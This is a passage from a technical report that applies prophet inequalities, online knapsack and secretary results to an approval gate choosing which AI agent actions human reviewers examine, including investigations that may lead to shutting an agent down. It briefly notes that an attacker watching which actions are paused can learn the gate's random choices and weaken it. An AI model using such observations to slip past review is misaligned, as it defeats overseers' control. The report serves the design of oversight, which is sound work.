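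If the operator also knows the order, working backwards gives the best rule. The gate has to keep track of the value x that it holds. Let W(t, x) be the expected net reward from that point when t actions are still to come, so that W(0, x) = x. Then

W(t, x) = E[ max( W(t−1, x), W(t−1, v) − fx ) ],

where v is the value of the next action. The gate swaps when the second term is larger. For the last action of the day, this means swapping when v is above (1 + f)x. Earlier in the day the gate should demand more, because it may have to release the new action as well.

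Ekbatani and colleagues also give a rule that achieves the best ratio without knowing the order. It ranks each value by the share of days, s, on which the day's highest value is lower. The gate draws a random starting threshold on this scale, below f/(1 + f), and holds the first action above it. While holding an action of rank s, it swaps only for one whose rank exceeds a limit, which for f of at least 1 is

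f/(1 + f) + √( s/(1 + f) ).

With f = 1, a gate holding an action of rank 0.18 swaps it only for one ranked above 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If the gate holds an action of rank 0.5 or higher, this limit is at least 1, so it never swaps again.

These limits are designed for the hardest streams, in which the values rise and each action has only a tiny chance of being worth anything. On other streams, the gate considers only actions that set a new high. It fills the gap between the old high and the new one with random imaginary values and applies the limits to those too. If the limits select an imaginary value, the gate takes the real action with the probability that leaves it holding the imaginary value on average. For example, if the gate holds a 3, a 9 arrives and the limits select an imaginary 6, it swaps with probability 1/2, which leaves it holding 6 on average. The gate needs information about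 which distribution each action comes from, such as whether the action is a file edit or a database change.

For f of at least 1, a version of the earlier two-action stream shows that no rule has a better ratio. The first action is again worth 1, and the second is worth 1 + f with probability 1/(1 + f) and 0 otherwise. A gate that waits for the second action gets 1 on average. A gate that holds the first and swaps if the second is valuable also gets 1, because a swap leaves it with 1 + f − f. The prophet gets (1 + 2f)/(1 + f) on average.

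With lower fees, the hardest streams are longer. For f = 0.5, the first action is worth 1, the second 1.68 with probability 0.59, and the third 2.52 with probability 0.18. The best rule averages 1.18 and the prophet 1.61. At each step, the gate does equally well by swapping or keeping what it holds, so being able to swap helps as little as possible.

### What the fee stands for in review

The motivating applications in these papers are advertising slots, hotel rooms and cloud computing. At an approval gate, releasing a held action could cause several kinds of loss, not all proportional to the action's value.

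The model best fits the harm from resuming an action that has gone out of date. In the earlier example, a change to a customer database had a 5% chance of causing 200 hours of harm, and reviewing it was worth 9 hours before subtracting the review's cost. Suppose other agents alter the database while the change is on hold, which raises its chance of being wrong to 5.5%. Releasing it then adds 0.005 × 200 = 1 hour of expected harm, so f is 1/9, or about 0.11. If the chance of error always rises by the same proportion and reviewers always catch the same share of errors, the fee is proportional to the value, as the model requires.

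The reviewer's lost preparation is closer to a fixed amount of time. Reading up on an action may take half an hour, whether an error in it would waste 10 hours or 200. The theory still applies if the gate ignores actions of low value. Half an hour is at most a tenth of the value of any action worth 5 hours or more, so if the gate considers only those actions and sets its rule for f = 0.1, the real fees are never higher than the model assumes. The gate then averts no harm on days when no action is worth at least 5 hours.

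The harm from delay depends on how long the gate has held the action, which the buyback model doesn't include. Holding a refund for ten minutes does little harm, but if it is held all day, the customer may complain. An operator could set f for the longest possible hold, which would be safe but would discourage swaps early in a hold, when they do little harm.

### Reviewing an action after it has run

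For some actions, a review after the gate lets them through can still prevent some of the harm, though less than a review beforehand would. A bank may be able to recall part of a transfer, and a developer can undo a bad file edit before much other work depends on it.

Benomar, Baudry and Perchet (2024), in *Lookback Prophet Inequalities*, model this with discount functions. If the chooser passes over an item of value x, they can still recover D_j(x) from it j steps later. D_j(x) never exceeds x, never increases as j grows, and never decreases as x grows. The values follow the prophet model, and the chooser also knows the discount functions. When the chooser stops, they receive the current item's value or the best discounted value among earlier items, whichever is higher.

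In the worst order, the best possible ratio depends on a single number, γ, the smallest share of an item's value that is always recoverable, however large or small the item and however long ago it passed. The best ratio is

1/(2 − γ).

If 40% of the harm from any transfer is always reversible, the guarantee is 0.625. If 80% is reversible, it is 0.833.

A single threshold θ achieves this, and the proof is close to the one for final choices. Let p be the probability that the day's highest value stays below θ. Then OPT has three parts: A, the part from days when the highest value stays below θ; θ(1 − p), the threshold's worth on all other days; and B, the average excess of the highest value above θ. The gate gets the middle part in full. It gets at least pB from the excesses, as in the earlier proof. On days when nothing reaches θ, it reviews the most valuable action late and recovers γA. So

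expected reward ≥ γA + θ(1 − p) + pB,

while OPT = A + θ(1 − p) + B. Since A is at most pθ, setting p = 1/(2 − γ) makes the reward at least p × OPT. With γ = 0, this threshold is the median of the day's highest value, as before. With γ = 0.5, the operator should raise it so that the highest value stays below it on two days out of three, because missing an action now costs less.

In the running example, a threshold of 10 averted no harm when choices were final. If half of the harm is reversible, the developer can review the action worth 9 at the end of the day and avert 4.5.

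Many natural discounts have γ = 0 and so do not improve the worst-case guarantee of 1/2:

- If a late review has a fixed extra cost, so that x becomes x − c, nothing is recoverable from small items. The hardest stream can simply consist of small values.
- If the recoverable share shrinks by a constant factor at each step, it approaches zero over time. A stream with long runs of worthless actions between the valuable ones makes every late review nearly useless.

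The second result depends on streams of unlimited length. Suppose the recoverable share shrinks by 1% per action and the agent never takes more than 50 actions a day. Then at least 60% of the value is always recoverable, so the guarantee for that agent is above 0.71. A fixed extra cost also matters less if every harmful action is worth much more than that cost. But one kind of irreversible action, such as deleting a folder without a backup, is enough to reduce γ to zero, even if everything else the agent does is easy to undo.

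If the actions arrive in random order, a γ of 0.4 raises the guarantee of a single threshold from 0.632 to at least 0.70. Benomar and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee more than 0.79 in this case. They also extend their results to random discounts, which would cover a bank that recovers the whole transfer on some attempts and nothing on others.

### Reviews that take time and may find nothing

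So far, this report has assumed that a review delivers its value immediately. *Prophet Inequalities with Delayed and Uncertain Acceptance* (Martinez, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, March 2026) studies a chooser who has to wait for the outcome. Its example is a student who applies for a flat, hears back later and may be turned down.

The results assume that the values follow the prophet model and that each selection succeeds with a known probability, independently of the values and of every other selection. They also assume that the delays are independent and follow one known distribution. Items that arrive while the chooser waits are lost. If a selection succeeds, the chooser receives the item's value and the process ends. Otherwise, the chooser receives nothing and resumes the search. The prophet knows in advance which selections would succeed and never has to wait.

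The closest parallel at an approval gate is a search for evidence that an agent has gone wrong. The reviewer picks a suspicious action and investigates it while the agent's other actions continue unreviewed. If the reviewer finds a serious fault, the operator shuts the agent down, and the value of the investigation is the harm the shutdown prevents. If the reviewer finds nothing, they look for another action to investigate.

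Let w be the average number of actions that pass during a review. The best guarantee is then

1/(w + 2)

of OPT, and no rule can do better for any distribution of delays with that average. With no delay, this is the familiar 1/2. If three actions pass during an average review, it is 1/5.

The proof compares the best rule's total expected reward, V, with the prophet's.

1. For each action, multiply its probability of success by the average amount by which its value exceeds V. The result is at most the average drop in the rule's expected future reward while a review of that action runs. Otherwise, the rule could do better by selecting the action more often.
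2. Add these drops over all possible starting points. Each step of the stream falls within at most w + 1 of the possible reviews on average, so the sum is at most (w + 1)V.
3. The prophet's reward is at most V plus the total of the excesses, so OPT is at most (w + 2)V.

A stream of 401 actions with w = 3 shows why the guarantee is so low. The first action is worth 100 and is certain to succeed. Each of the other 400 has a tiny chance of success but would be worth so much that its expected value is 1. A reviewer who passes over the first action has time for only about 100 of the others, and so expects about 100, the same as the first action is worth. The prophet loses no time on failures and expects almost 500.

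The guarantee therefore depends heavily on review speed. An agent system that takes 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day takes about 21 during a ten-minute review, so its guarantee is only about 4%. A single coding agent that stops while the developer checks its command takes no other actions during the review, so its guarantee remains 1/2. The model does not allow other actions to wait in a queue for the reviewer.

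Better scores do not improve the guarantee. Martinez and colleagues also consider a chooser who knows every value in advance, but not the delays or which selections will succeed. In the worst case, this chooser also gets only 1/(w + 2) of OPT. The ordinary chooser always gets at least half as much as the better-informed one, whatever the delay.

Uncertainty about success reduces the guarantee only if there is also a delay. If a failed review takes no time, the reviewer can move straight on to the next action, and the problem becomes the ordinary prophet problem with values of zero for the reviews that would fail. A single threshold then guarantees 1/2. In this case, a chooser who knows the values in advance gets at least 1/(2 − p) of OPT, where p is now the lowest probability of success. If every review has at least a 50% chance of success, the chooser gets at least 2/3 of OPT.

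Independent success is a strong assumption for reviews of one agent, because a reviewer who misses a recurring flaw once may miss it every time. Martinez and colleagues show that the ratio can fall sharply when successes are correlated. They leave open whether a single threshold is still the best worst-case rule when reviews take time.

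## Reviews of unequal length and reviewers with different skills

If one command takes two minutes to check and another takes an hour, the reviewer's capacity is better measured in minutes than in number of reviews. Choosing which actions to review is then a knapsack problem, the problem of packing items of different sizes and values into a bag of fixed capacity. OPT becomes the highest total value of any set of actions the reviewer could check in the time available. We assume that when an action arrives, the gate knows how long its review will take.

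### Why keeping the best set is no longer safe

When all reviews take equally long and swaps are free, the gate can match the prophet by always holding the best actions so far. This fails when lengths differ. Suppose the reviewer has 100 minutes and three actions arrive:

| Action | Minutes to review | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 80 | 6 |
| 3 | 70 | 5 |

The first two reviews do not fit in the budget together, so the best set after two arrivals is the second action alone, and the gate releases the first. The third review would have fitted exactly alongside the first, for a total of 10, but the first action has already run, so the gate ends the day with 6.

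When reviews differ in length, a released action can become useful again, because its usefulness also depends on which later reviews fit beside it. This can't happen when all reviews are the same length. Keeping the first action would also have been risky, since the stream might have ended after two actions.

*Removable Online Knapsack and Advice* (2020) formalizes this problem. The chooser may remove any packed items to make room for a new one, and learns how many items there are only at the end. Removal, which corresponds to the gate's releases, carries no penalty but is permanent.

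### Guarantees when releases are free

In the simplest case, a review's value is proportional to its length, so every minute of review averts the same amount of harm. The gate's task is then to fill as much of the reviewer's time as possible. Gehnen, Güven and Stocker (2025), in *Stealing From the Dragon's Hoard*, credit Iwama and Taketomi with finding that the best ratio for rules that use no randomness is 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio.

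A short stream shows why the gate cannot do much better. With 100 minutes available, a 39-minute review arrives, followed by a 62-minute one. The two don't fit together, so the gate must drop one. If it keeps the first, the stream ends, and the gate has filled 39 minutes, which is 63% of the 62 it could have filled. If it keeps the second, a 61-minute review arrives. The first and third reviews would have filled all 100 minutes, but the gate has filled only 62.

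To secure 0.618, the gate can treat reviews of up to 38.2 minutes as short and those between 38.2 and 61.8 minutes as medium. It holds every short review and the shortest medium one. As soon as it can fill at least 61.8 minutes, it does so and makes no more changes. The argument covers four cases:

- A review longer than 61.8 minutes is enough by itself.
- If the short reviews overflow the budget, the gate releases them one at a time until the rest fit. Each frees at most 38.2 minutes, so at least 61.8 remain filled.
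- If any two medium reviews fit together, they fill more than 76 minutes. The gate will find such a pair, because the medium review it holds is the shortest so far.
- If none of this happens, the prophet can review at most one medium action and all the short ones. The gate does the same with a different medium action, which takes at least 38.2/61.8 = 0.618 times as long.

When values are unrelated to lengths, no deterministic rule guarantees any fixed share of OPT. Suppose the first review takes all 100 minutes and is worth 100. Up to 100 one-minute reviews, worth 10 each, then arrive. While the gate holds the long review, it has no room for a short one. If it ever releases the long review for a short one, the stream ends and the gate has 10, while OPT is at least 100. If it never does, all the short reviews arrive and the gate ends with 100, while OPT is 1,000. Either way it gets at most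 a tenth of OPT, and dividing the day into smaller units can push that share toward zero.

The gate can raise the guarantee to one half by choosing one of two rules with equal probability at the start of the day. The first rule holds only the most valuable action so far. The second ranks actions by value per minute and holds them from the top until the next one does not fit. OPT is at most the value of the actions held by the second rule plus the value of the action that did not fit, which is worth no more than the day's most valuable action. The totals from the two rules therefore add up to at least OPT, so their average is at least OPT/2.

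The table gives the ratios that Gehnen and colleagues list for free removal, converted to shares of OPT.

| Values | Deterministic rule | Randomized rule | Limit for randomized rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to length | 0.618 | 0.700 | 0.788 |
| Any | none | 0.500 | 0.731 |

An attacker who can see which actions the gate pauses may soon learn how the coin fell, which removes the benefit of tossing it. A limit on review length is more robust. *Leveraging Recourse and Size Bounds for Online Knapsack with Removable Items* (Fotakis, Gourvès and colleagues, 2026) cites a deterministic rule by Babaioff, Hartline and Kleinberg for the case where no review takes more than a share u of the time, with u below one half. The rule guarantees 1 − 2u of OPT, whatever the reviews are worth. If the longest review takes a tenth of the day, the guarantee is 0.8 of OPT. The rule also allows the buyback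 fee from the last section. With a fee rate of 0.1, the guarantee falls to 0.8 × 0.537, or about 0.43. An operator with a few very long reviews may therefore do better to assign those to a separate reviewer.

### Bringing released actions back

In the three-action example, the gate would have matched the prophet if it could have recalled the first action. The knapsack literature calls this a recourse operation. Fotakis and colleagues cite a best ratio of (r + 1)/(r + 2) for r recalls when value is proportional to length and r is 1, 2 or 3. One recall therefore raises the guarantee from 0.618 to 0.667, and three raise it to 0.8.

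Their own contribution is to combine recalls with a known limit on length.

| Longest review, as a share of the budget | Guarantee with releases only | Guarantee with one recall |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 5/8 | 0.618 | 0.750 |
| 1/3 | 0.768 | 0.800 |

For the last row, the rule treats reviews that take between a fifth and a third of the budget as large. When the large reviews no longer all fit, it keeps the two shortest and the longest of them, along with every smaller review. The two shortest are useful if four large reviews can fit together, which would fill more than 80% of the budget. The longest is useful if only three can fit but could still fill that much. In either case, the gate needs to recall at most one action to complete the set.

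More generally, if k is at least 3 and no review takes more than 1/k of the budget, the gate can guarantee (k + 1)/(k + 2) with at most k/2 recalls. Recalls help most when reviews can be long. Fotakis and colleagues suspect that a single recall makes little difference when every review is very short.

An operator who does not know the limit on review length in advance can estimate it from the longest review so far, but the gate then secures less. If no review takes more than a quarter of the budget, a gate that is given this limit secures 0.809 without recalls. A gate that has to estimate it secures 0.707 without recalls, or 0.768 with one.

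These results assume that rejected items can wait without loss and that only bringing them back carries a penalty. At an approval gate, recalling an action usually takes almost no effort, but the wait may do harm. A review desk can recall only actions that are still pending after the gate has passed them over, such as a refund in a payment queue. For actions that have already run, the desk can use only the late review described in the last section, which may recover just part of the value.

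If waiting is the scarce resource, a better model limits the minutes of pending reviews the gate may hold. Han, Kawase and colleagues (2019), in *Online Knapsack Problems with a Resource Buffer*, study a chooser who can store items totaling up to R times the knapsack's capacity, remove stored items along the way, and pick the best set that fits at the end. This is the knapsack version of holding k actions when only ℓ count.

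With R = 1 and arbitrary values, no deterministic rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of OPT. The best ratio is R − 1 for R between 1 and 1.5, and 1/2 for R between 1.5 and 2. A gate that may hold 150 minutes of reviews for a 100-minute reviewer (R = 1.5) guarantees at least half of OPT, whatever the values and the order. In the three-action example, this gate can hold the first two actions. When the third arrives, it releases the second and ends with the full 10.

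As R grows, the ratio approaches 1, but no rule can achieve more than (R + 1)/(R + 2), which is 0.75 for R = 2 and 0.92 for R = 10. The proof uses a sequence of reviews that each take almost the whole budget, each slightly shorter and less valuable than the one before. The gate cannot hold them all, and whichever one it releases, a tiny review then arrives that fits in the budget with the released one but not with any of the more valuable ones.

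### Random order when choices are final

If the gate cannot release a decision it has held for review, and has no advance information about the decisions' values, it can guarantee a fixed fraction of OPT only if decisions arrive in random order. When the budget allows only one review, Dynkin's rule guarantees 1/e of OPT, about 0.368. No rule for reviews of unequal length (a knapsack problem) can guarantee more, because every review might use the whole budget, leaving room for only one. Whether any rule could guarantee 1/e for unequal lengths was an open question until July 2026.

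*Knapsack Secretary Through Boosting* (Abels, Ladewig and colleagues, 2022) achieves a competitive ratio of 1/e when the budget is two units and each item takes one or two. Its rule multiplies the value of one-unit items by a factor between about 1.40 and 1.58, then ignores the lengths.

Two groups then showed independently that no rule can guarantee 1/e in general. Balkanski, Chatzitheodorou and colleagues (2026), in *The Knapsack Secretary Problem is Strictly Harder Than the Secretary Problem*, prove that no rule, even a randomized one, can guarantee 1/e − 0.0001. Garbea, Patel and Pountourakis (2026), in *Knapsack Secretary is not 1/e-Competitive*, lower the limit further, to 0.36437.

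Both proofs use streams in which most reviews are short and equally valuable, and the reviewer has time for all the short ones. An unknown number of other reviews, possibly none, each take the whole budget and are worth vastly more. Once the gate holds even one action for a short review, too little of the budget remains for a long one.

On a day without long reviews, the gate gets only the short ones that arrive after it stops waiting. To secure a 1/e share, it must stop waiting by the time 63% of the stream has passed. On a day with many long reviews, it should follow Dynkin's rule and pass over the long ones in the first 37% of the stream. But a gate that does both catches a lone long review only if it arrives between those two points, which happens about 26% of the time. The gate can take a long review earlier if few have arrived so far, but this worsens its results on days when many more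 are still to come.

The exact values of the long reviews might contain information about how many there are. Both groups rule this out by choosing values that are extremely far apart and do not reveal whether higher ones remain. The problem then depends only on how many long reviews have appeared, when they arrived and which is the best so far. Balkanski and colleagues use a linear program to bound how well the best rule can do on this simpler problem, and Garbea and colleagues bound it by working backwards.

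The loss compared with 1/e is less than 1%, so the result matters more for theory than for an operator. A larger practical concern is that the known rules fall far short of the limit. The first one, from 2007, secured 1/(10e), or about 0.04. Balkanski and colleagues raise the best known guarantee from 0.153 to 1/5.59, about 0.18, with a rule in three phases:

1. The gate lets every action through and records its value and length.
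2. It holds the next action worth more than all those in the first phase, if one appears within a set period.
3. If none appears, it considers only reviews that take at most half the budget. For each arrival, it recomputes which of the actions seen so far it would choose by value per minute, and holds the new action if it is among them and still fits.

When every review takes either one unit or the whole budget, Garbea and colleagues reach 1/5.10, about 0.196. Their gate only observes for the first 36.6% of the stream, can select a long review until 62.6% has passed, and then selects short ones.

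Being able to release actions without penalty therefore helps more in this problem than having them arrive in random order. A gate that can release actions and randomize its choices guarantees 0.5 in any order, while a gate whose choices are final cannot guarantee 0.365 when the order is random.

### Matching actions to qualified reviewers

Reviewers also differ in what they can check. Suppose a desk has a senior reviewer who can check anything and a database reviewer who can check only database changes, and each has time for one review. The desk can review a set of actions if it can give each one to a different qualified reviewer. It can review both a database change and a permission change, but not two permission changes.

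Sets of this kind form a matroid, which has two properties. Any subset of an allowed set is also allowed. And if one allowed set has more members than another, at least one member of the larger set can join the smaller one without breaking the rules. Knapsacks lack the second property. In the three-action example, the 30-minute and 70-minute reviews fit together, but neither fits with the 80-minute review.

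Because of the second property, the gate can again safely keep the best set so far. An action in the best set for the whole day is also in the best set at every moment after it arrives. If swaps and reassignments of reviewers are free, the gate can match the prophet even when skills differ.

*The Multiple-Choice Matroid Secretary Problem* (Ortiz-Angel and Soto, 2026) gives a way to use extra holds when the gate cannot swap freely. Its example assigns clients to seats, but actions can replace the clients and reviewers the seats. The actions arrive in random order, and each one's value and qualified reviewers are revealed on arrival. The gate collects a pool of held actions that J separate assignments could cover, each giving every reviewer at most one action. Every held action stays in the pool until the end of the day, when the desk discards the provisional assignments and computes the best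 one for the whole pool.

Their rule gives each reviewer a list with J places. When an action arrives, the gate does the following:

1. It computes the best assignment for all actions seen so far, including those it has let through.
2. If the new action is not part of that assignment, the gate lets it through.
3. Otherwise, it looks up which reviewer the assignment gives the action to, and holds the action if that reviewer's list has a free place. The places open at fixed times. With J = 2, the first opens after 22.3% of the stream and the second after 36.8%.

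These are the starting points of the best rule for one review and two holds. For every J, the best rule for one review and J holds has a fixed probability of catching the highest value, such as 0.591 for J = 2. Each action that the prophet would review ends up with a reviewer with that same probability, so the gate's expected total is at least that share of OPT. No rule can guarantee every such action a higher probability, because a desk with one reviewer is a special case.

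The proof follows one action that the prophet would review and the reviewer it is assigned on arrival. Suppose i actions have arrived before it, enough to occupy every reviewer. The best assignment gives that reviewer exactly one of them, and in a random order that earlier action is the latest of the i to arrive with probability 1/i. The latest of i values is the highest so far with the same probability, so rivals for the reviewer's list appear in the same pattern as new highs in the problem with one reviewer. The gate holds the followed action exactly when the rule for one reviewer would catch the highest value. Once the action is in the pool, the final assignment will include it.

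The final assignment matters because the provisional one can turn out to be poor. Suppose a database change worth 6 arrives after the observation period, and the gate puts it on the senior reviewer's list. A permission change worth 8 follows, which only the senior reviewer can check. With two places on the list, the gate keeps both, and at the end the database change moves to the database reviewer, for a total of 14. If the first assignment were fixed, the senior reviewer would have to drop one of the two, and the total would be at most 8. Ortiz-Angel and Soto point out that rules that assign each decision immediately and resolve conflicts by discarding decisions cannot approach OPT, even when all values are equal and the order is random. With a final reassignment, the guarantee approaches 1 as J grows.

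### Sharing spare holds

An operator may also want to limit the total number of paused actions. Ortiz-Angel and Soto study this limit with a simpler rule, in which all places on the lists open at the same time. The table gives the rule's guarantees for a desk with very many reviewers who each complete one review.

| Total holds per reviewer, on average | At most 2 on any list | At most 3 | At most 5 | At most 10 |
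|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.587 | 0.726 | 0.850 | 0.865 |
| 3 | 0.587 | 0.726 | 0.877 | 0.950 |

A desk that allows two holds per reviewer does much better if the reviewers share them. It secures 0.587 with a strict limit of two on each reviewer's list, and 0.865 if a list can grow to ten while the total stays the same. The number of good candidates for each reviewer varies by chance, so under a strict limit some lists run out of room while others have unused places.

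The gain is less certain for small desks, because their total varies more. In one example with 1.5 holds per reviewer, the proof requires 22 reviewers to bring the guarantee within 0.1 of its value for a desk without a total limit. When reviewers complete many reviews a day, the variation on each reviewer's list averages out. As the number of daily reviews per reviewer grows, the guarantee with J times as many holds as reviews approaches 1 − e^(−J), which is 0.865 for J = 2.

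In this model, an action has the same value whichever qualified reviewer takes it. That is doubtful for human review, because the chance of noticing an error, d, depends on the reviewer. A database specialist may catch most of the faults in a migration that a formally qualified generalist would miss.

The generalized assignment problem allows for both unequal lengths and reviewers with different skills. Each reviewer has a time limit, and an action's value and length can depend on who reviews it. The knapsack problem is a special case, so here too no rule that makes final choices as actions arrive in random order can guarantee 1/e. The best guarantee that Balkanski and colleagues cite for the generalized assignment problem is (1 − ln 2)/2, or about 0.153.

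## Whether a calibration sample is enough

Many of the rules so far require the operator to know how the values are distributed, or at least how many actions exceed each score on an average day. Operators usually have a log instead. They can use it to set a threshold, which requires only past scores, and a gate can record a score for every action, including those that nobody reviewed. They can also use it to check that a high score means more harm, but this requires past actions whose errors someone has labelled, and these are much scarcer. We assume for now that the scores are correct and only their distribution is unknown.

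### One past day and one review

Wang's rule for a single review uses one past value for each position in the stream, such as the scores from one earlier day. The highest of these is the threshold, and the gate holds the first action that exceeds it. Suppose the earlier day's scores were

5, 2, 8, 1, 6, 3, 7, 2, 4, 1.

The threshold is then 8. On the running stream (3, 1, 7, 2, 9, 4, 1, 8, 2, 6), the gate lets the first four actions through and holds the 9.

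The rule guarantees half of OPT, and no rule can guarantee more, even with full knowledge of the distributions. The proof uses the fact that the past value and today's value at each position come from the same distribution, so we can treat them as two draws and let a fair coin decide which is the past one. It is then enough to show that, for any such pairs, the gate gets at least half of what the prophet gets, averaged over the coin tosses.

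Take two actions. The pair for the first is 9 and 4, and the pair for the second is 7 and 6. The coins have four equally likely outcomes:

| Today's values | Past values | Threshold | Prophet gets | Gate gets, in the worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7 | 4, 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| 9, 6 | 4, 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 4, 7 | 9, 6 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 4, 6 | 9, 7 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The prophet averages 7.75 and the gate 4, which is just over half. The general argument has four steps.

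1. Sort all the values from the highest down, as y₁, y₂ and so on, and stop at the first one whose partner has already appeared. Call it yₘ₊₁. The m values above it belong to different positions, so their coins are independent.
2. For j up to m, the prophet gets yⱼ if it is today's value and all the higher ones are past values, which has probability 1/2ʲ. If all m are past values, then yₘ₊₁ must be today's, because its partner is in the past. The prophet gets it with probability 1/2ᵐ.
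3. In the worst order, the gate holds the lowest of today's values above the threshold. For j below m, this is yⱼ if the first j values are all today's and the next one is in the past, which has probability 1/2ʲ⁺¹. If the first m are all today's, then yₘ₊₁ is in the past and the gate gets yₘ. This has probability 1/2ᵐ.
4. For each value above yₘ, the gate's probability is exactly half the prophet's. The prophet gets yₘ or yₘ₊₁ with total probability 2/2ᵐ, and the gate gets yₘ, the larger of the two, with half that probability. The gate's average is therefore at least half the prophet's.

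The guarantee holds even against an almighty adversary, who knows every value in advance, because the third step already assumes the worst order. The log can be in a different order from today's stream, as long as the mix of actions is the same. The rule only compares values, so distorting the scores doesn't affect it as long as their ranking stays the same.

An operator who uses the highest value from one past day as the threshold cannot add a safety margin. Wang shows that multiplying this threshold by any fixed number other than 1 destroys the guarantee. Suppose the first action is always worth 1, and the second is worth a million on 1% of days and otherwise nothing. If the operator sets the threshold 10% below the highest past value, the gate will nearly always spend the review on the first action. It then catches a million-value action only if the past day had one too, and gets about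 1% of OPT. With the exact threshold, the first action usually ties with its own past value. A coin toss breaks the tie, so half the time the review is still free for the second action. A threshold 10% too high fails even if every day has a single action worth 1, because the gate never holds it. An operator who knows the mean of the day's highest value can safely use half of it as the threshold, as in the standard rule, but should not halve the highest value of a single past day.

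A larger log can lower the guarantee if it lacks dates. Ezra (2024), in *Prophet Inequality from Samples*, proves that a chooser who receives a larger set of undated past values cannot guarantee 1/2. Among rules that use the value at a fixed rank in the set as the threshold, the best guarantees 0.433. If the log shows which scores belong to which day, the operator can avoid this loss by using only one day's scores.

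### Several reviews and spare holds

Ezra and colleagues extend the idea to ℓ-out-of-k selection, in which the gate may hold k actions but only the best ℓ of them count. They set the threshold at the (ℓ + k)/2-th highest past value, and the gate holds the first k actions above it.

With two reviews and four holds, the rank is 3. The third-highest score in the log above is 6, so on the running stream the gate holds the 7, the 9 and the 8. The last action, worth 6, ties with the threshold, so a random tie-break determines whether the gate holds it too. Either way, the developer reviews the 9 and the 8, for a total of 17, the same as the prophet's.

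The rule gets all ℓ of the best actions if at least ℓ and at most k of today's actions exceed the threshold. Setting the threshold at the past value of rank τ = (ℓ + k)/2, halfway between these limits, leaves a margin of (k − ℓ)/2 on either side. The margin has to be wide enough to cover the random variation in how many of today's values exceed the threshold. If the highest values all belong to different positions, this number is like the number of tails before the τth head in the coin tosses from the last proof. It averages τ, with a standard deviation of √(2τ) = √(ℓ + k).

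For two reviews and four holds, the margin is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2.4. The number of actions above the threshold falls between two and four on only 46% of days, so the perfect result in the example was partly luck. For 25 reviews and 51 holds, the margin is 13 and the standard deviation is 8.7, and the gate gets all 25 of the best actions on about 88% of days, even when actions arrive in the worst order.

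The theorem puts the guarantee at

1 − ℓ × e^(−Θ((k−ℓ)²/k)),

where Θ stands for an unspecified constant factor. The fraction (k − ℓ)²/k grows with the square of the margin divided by the standard deviation. A gate with few spare holds therefore gains almost nothing from the formula, but once the margin is several standard deviations wide, the loss shrinks very fast.

The proof also gives explicit constants. When (ℓ + k)/2 is a whole number, the guarantee is at least

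1 − 4ℓ × e^(−(k−ℓ)²/(32k)).

This guarantee is above zero only with at least 72 holds for two reviews and at least 195 for 25. Guaranteeing 90% with 25 reviews requires 269 holds. These numbers are far higher than one would expect from the coin tosses, because the proof uses a loose bound on the chance of missing the range and then multiplies that chance by 2ℓ. An operator who knows the average number of actions above each score can get a much better guarantee. For two reviews and two swaps, the threshold based on those averages gave a guarantee of 0.791, while the one-sample formula gives none.

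Ezra and colleagues point out that Alaei's rule, which never swaps, has the better guarantee when there are fewer than about √(ℓ log ℓ) spare holds. Alaei's rule requires knowing the distributions, but *Prophet Inequalities with Limited Information* (Azar, Kleinberg and Weinberg, 2013) gives a rule that matches its rate of improvement with one past value per position. This rule also never swaps, and the share of OPT it loses shrinks in proportion to 1/√ℓ.

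A single sample also limits what any rule can achieve. However many of the k held actions count, no rule that has only one past value per position can guarantee more than

1 − 2^(−(2k+1))/(k + 1).

This is 0.9896 for two holds and 0.9996 for four. The proof uses a log with only low values and a stream of k + 1 actions, each worth far more than everything before it. The gate would have to hold all of them, because the log doesn't show whether a larger one will follow. It can hold only k, so there is one action that it passes over with probability at least 1/(k + 1). An adversary can then choose distributions that look the same up to that action but never produce a larger value afterwards.

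When the number of spare holds is proportional to ℓ, the ceiling and the guarantee both approach 1 exponentially fast in k, so any other single-sample rule can improve on the midpoint threshold by at most a constant factor in the exponent.

### How much a longer log adds

When actions arrive in the worst order, one past value per action is enough to achieve the best possible ratio for a single review. The best possible ratio is higher under more favorable arrival models, and a longer log brings a rule closer to it.

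| What the operator knows | Worst order | Random order | One common distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past values for a vanishing share of n | near 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| One past value per action | 0.500 | 0.635 | 0.671 |
| Many past values per action | 0.500 | close to the best possible | close to 0.745 |
| Only the mean of the day's highest value | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.742 |

When values share one distribution, the usefulness of a log depends on its length relative to the day. *Prophet Inequalities for I.I.D. Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* (2018) proves that a log much shorter than the day gives no improvement on Dynkin's 1/e, while n − 1 past values are enough for 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, on a day of n actions. With at most n past values, no rule can exceed 0.693. Recognizing the best of 1,000 actions requires an estimate of how high a one-in-a-thousand score is, and 30 past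 scores provide almost no information about that.

Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg (2019) show in *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples* that a log covering a fixed number of days is enough to come within any chosen distance ε of 0.745. Their bound on the number of days grows in proportion to 1/ε⁶, and later work reduced this to 1/ε.

When the distributions differ and the order is either random or picked by the chooser, nobody knows the best possible ratio. *Prophet Inequalities Require Only a Constant Number of Samples* (Cristi and Ziliotto, 2023) proves that a fixed number of past values per action is still enough to get within ε of it, however long the stream is. But the number of values grows in proportion to 1/ε⁵, which is 100,000 for ε = 0.1 before any constant factor, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

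Part of Cristi and Ziliotto's proof bears on rare disasters, which a log is likely to miss. Suppose one of 1,000 actions is certain to be worth 0.73. Each of the others has a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 1,000 × a, and is otherwise worth nothing. The operator doesn't know a and can't learn it from the log, because a past day almost certainly contains only zeros for these 999 actions. Cristi and Ziliotto show that the operator can still guarantee about 0.73 of OPT, as much as if a were known. More generally, a rule can approach the best ratio even if the operator doesn't know how large the extreme values are. The operator does need to know where the extremes begin, and that they are rare enough for most days to pass without one.

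### Knowing only a mean

Some operators keep summaries instead of full logs. *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) studies a chooser who knows only the number of actions and the mean of the day's highest value. Earlier work had shown that half the mean is an optimal threshold for the worst order. The new results are for the other two models, where the previous best guarantee from the mean alone was 1 − 1/e.

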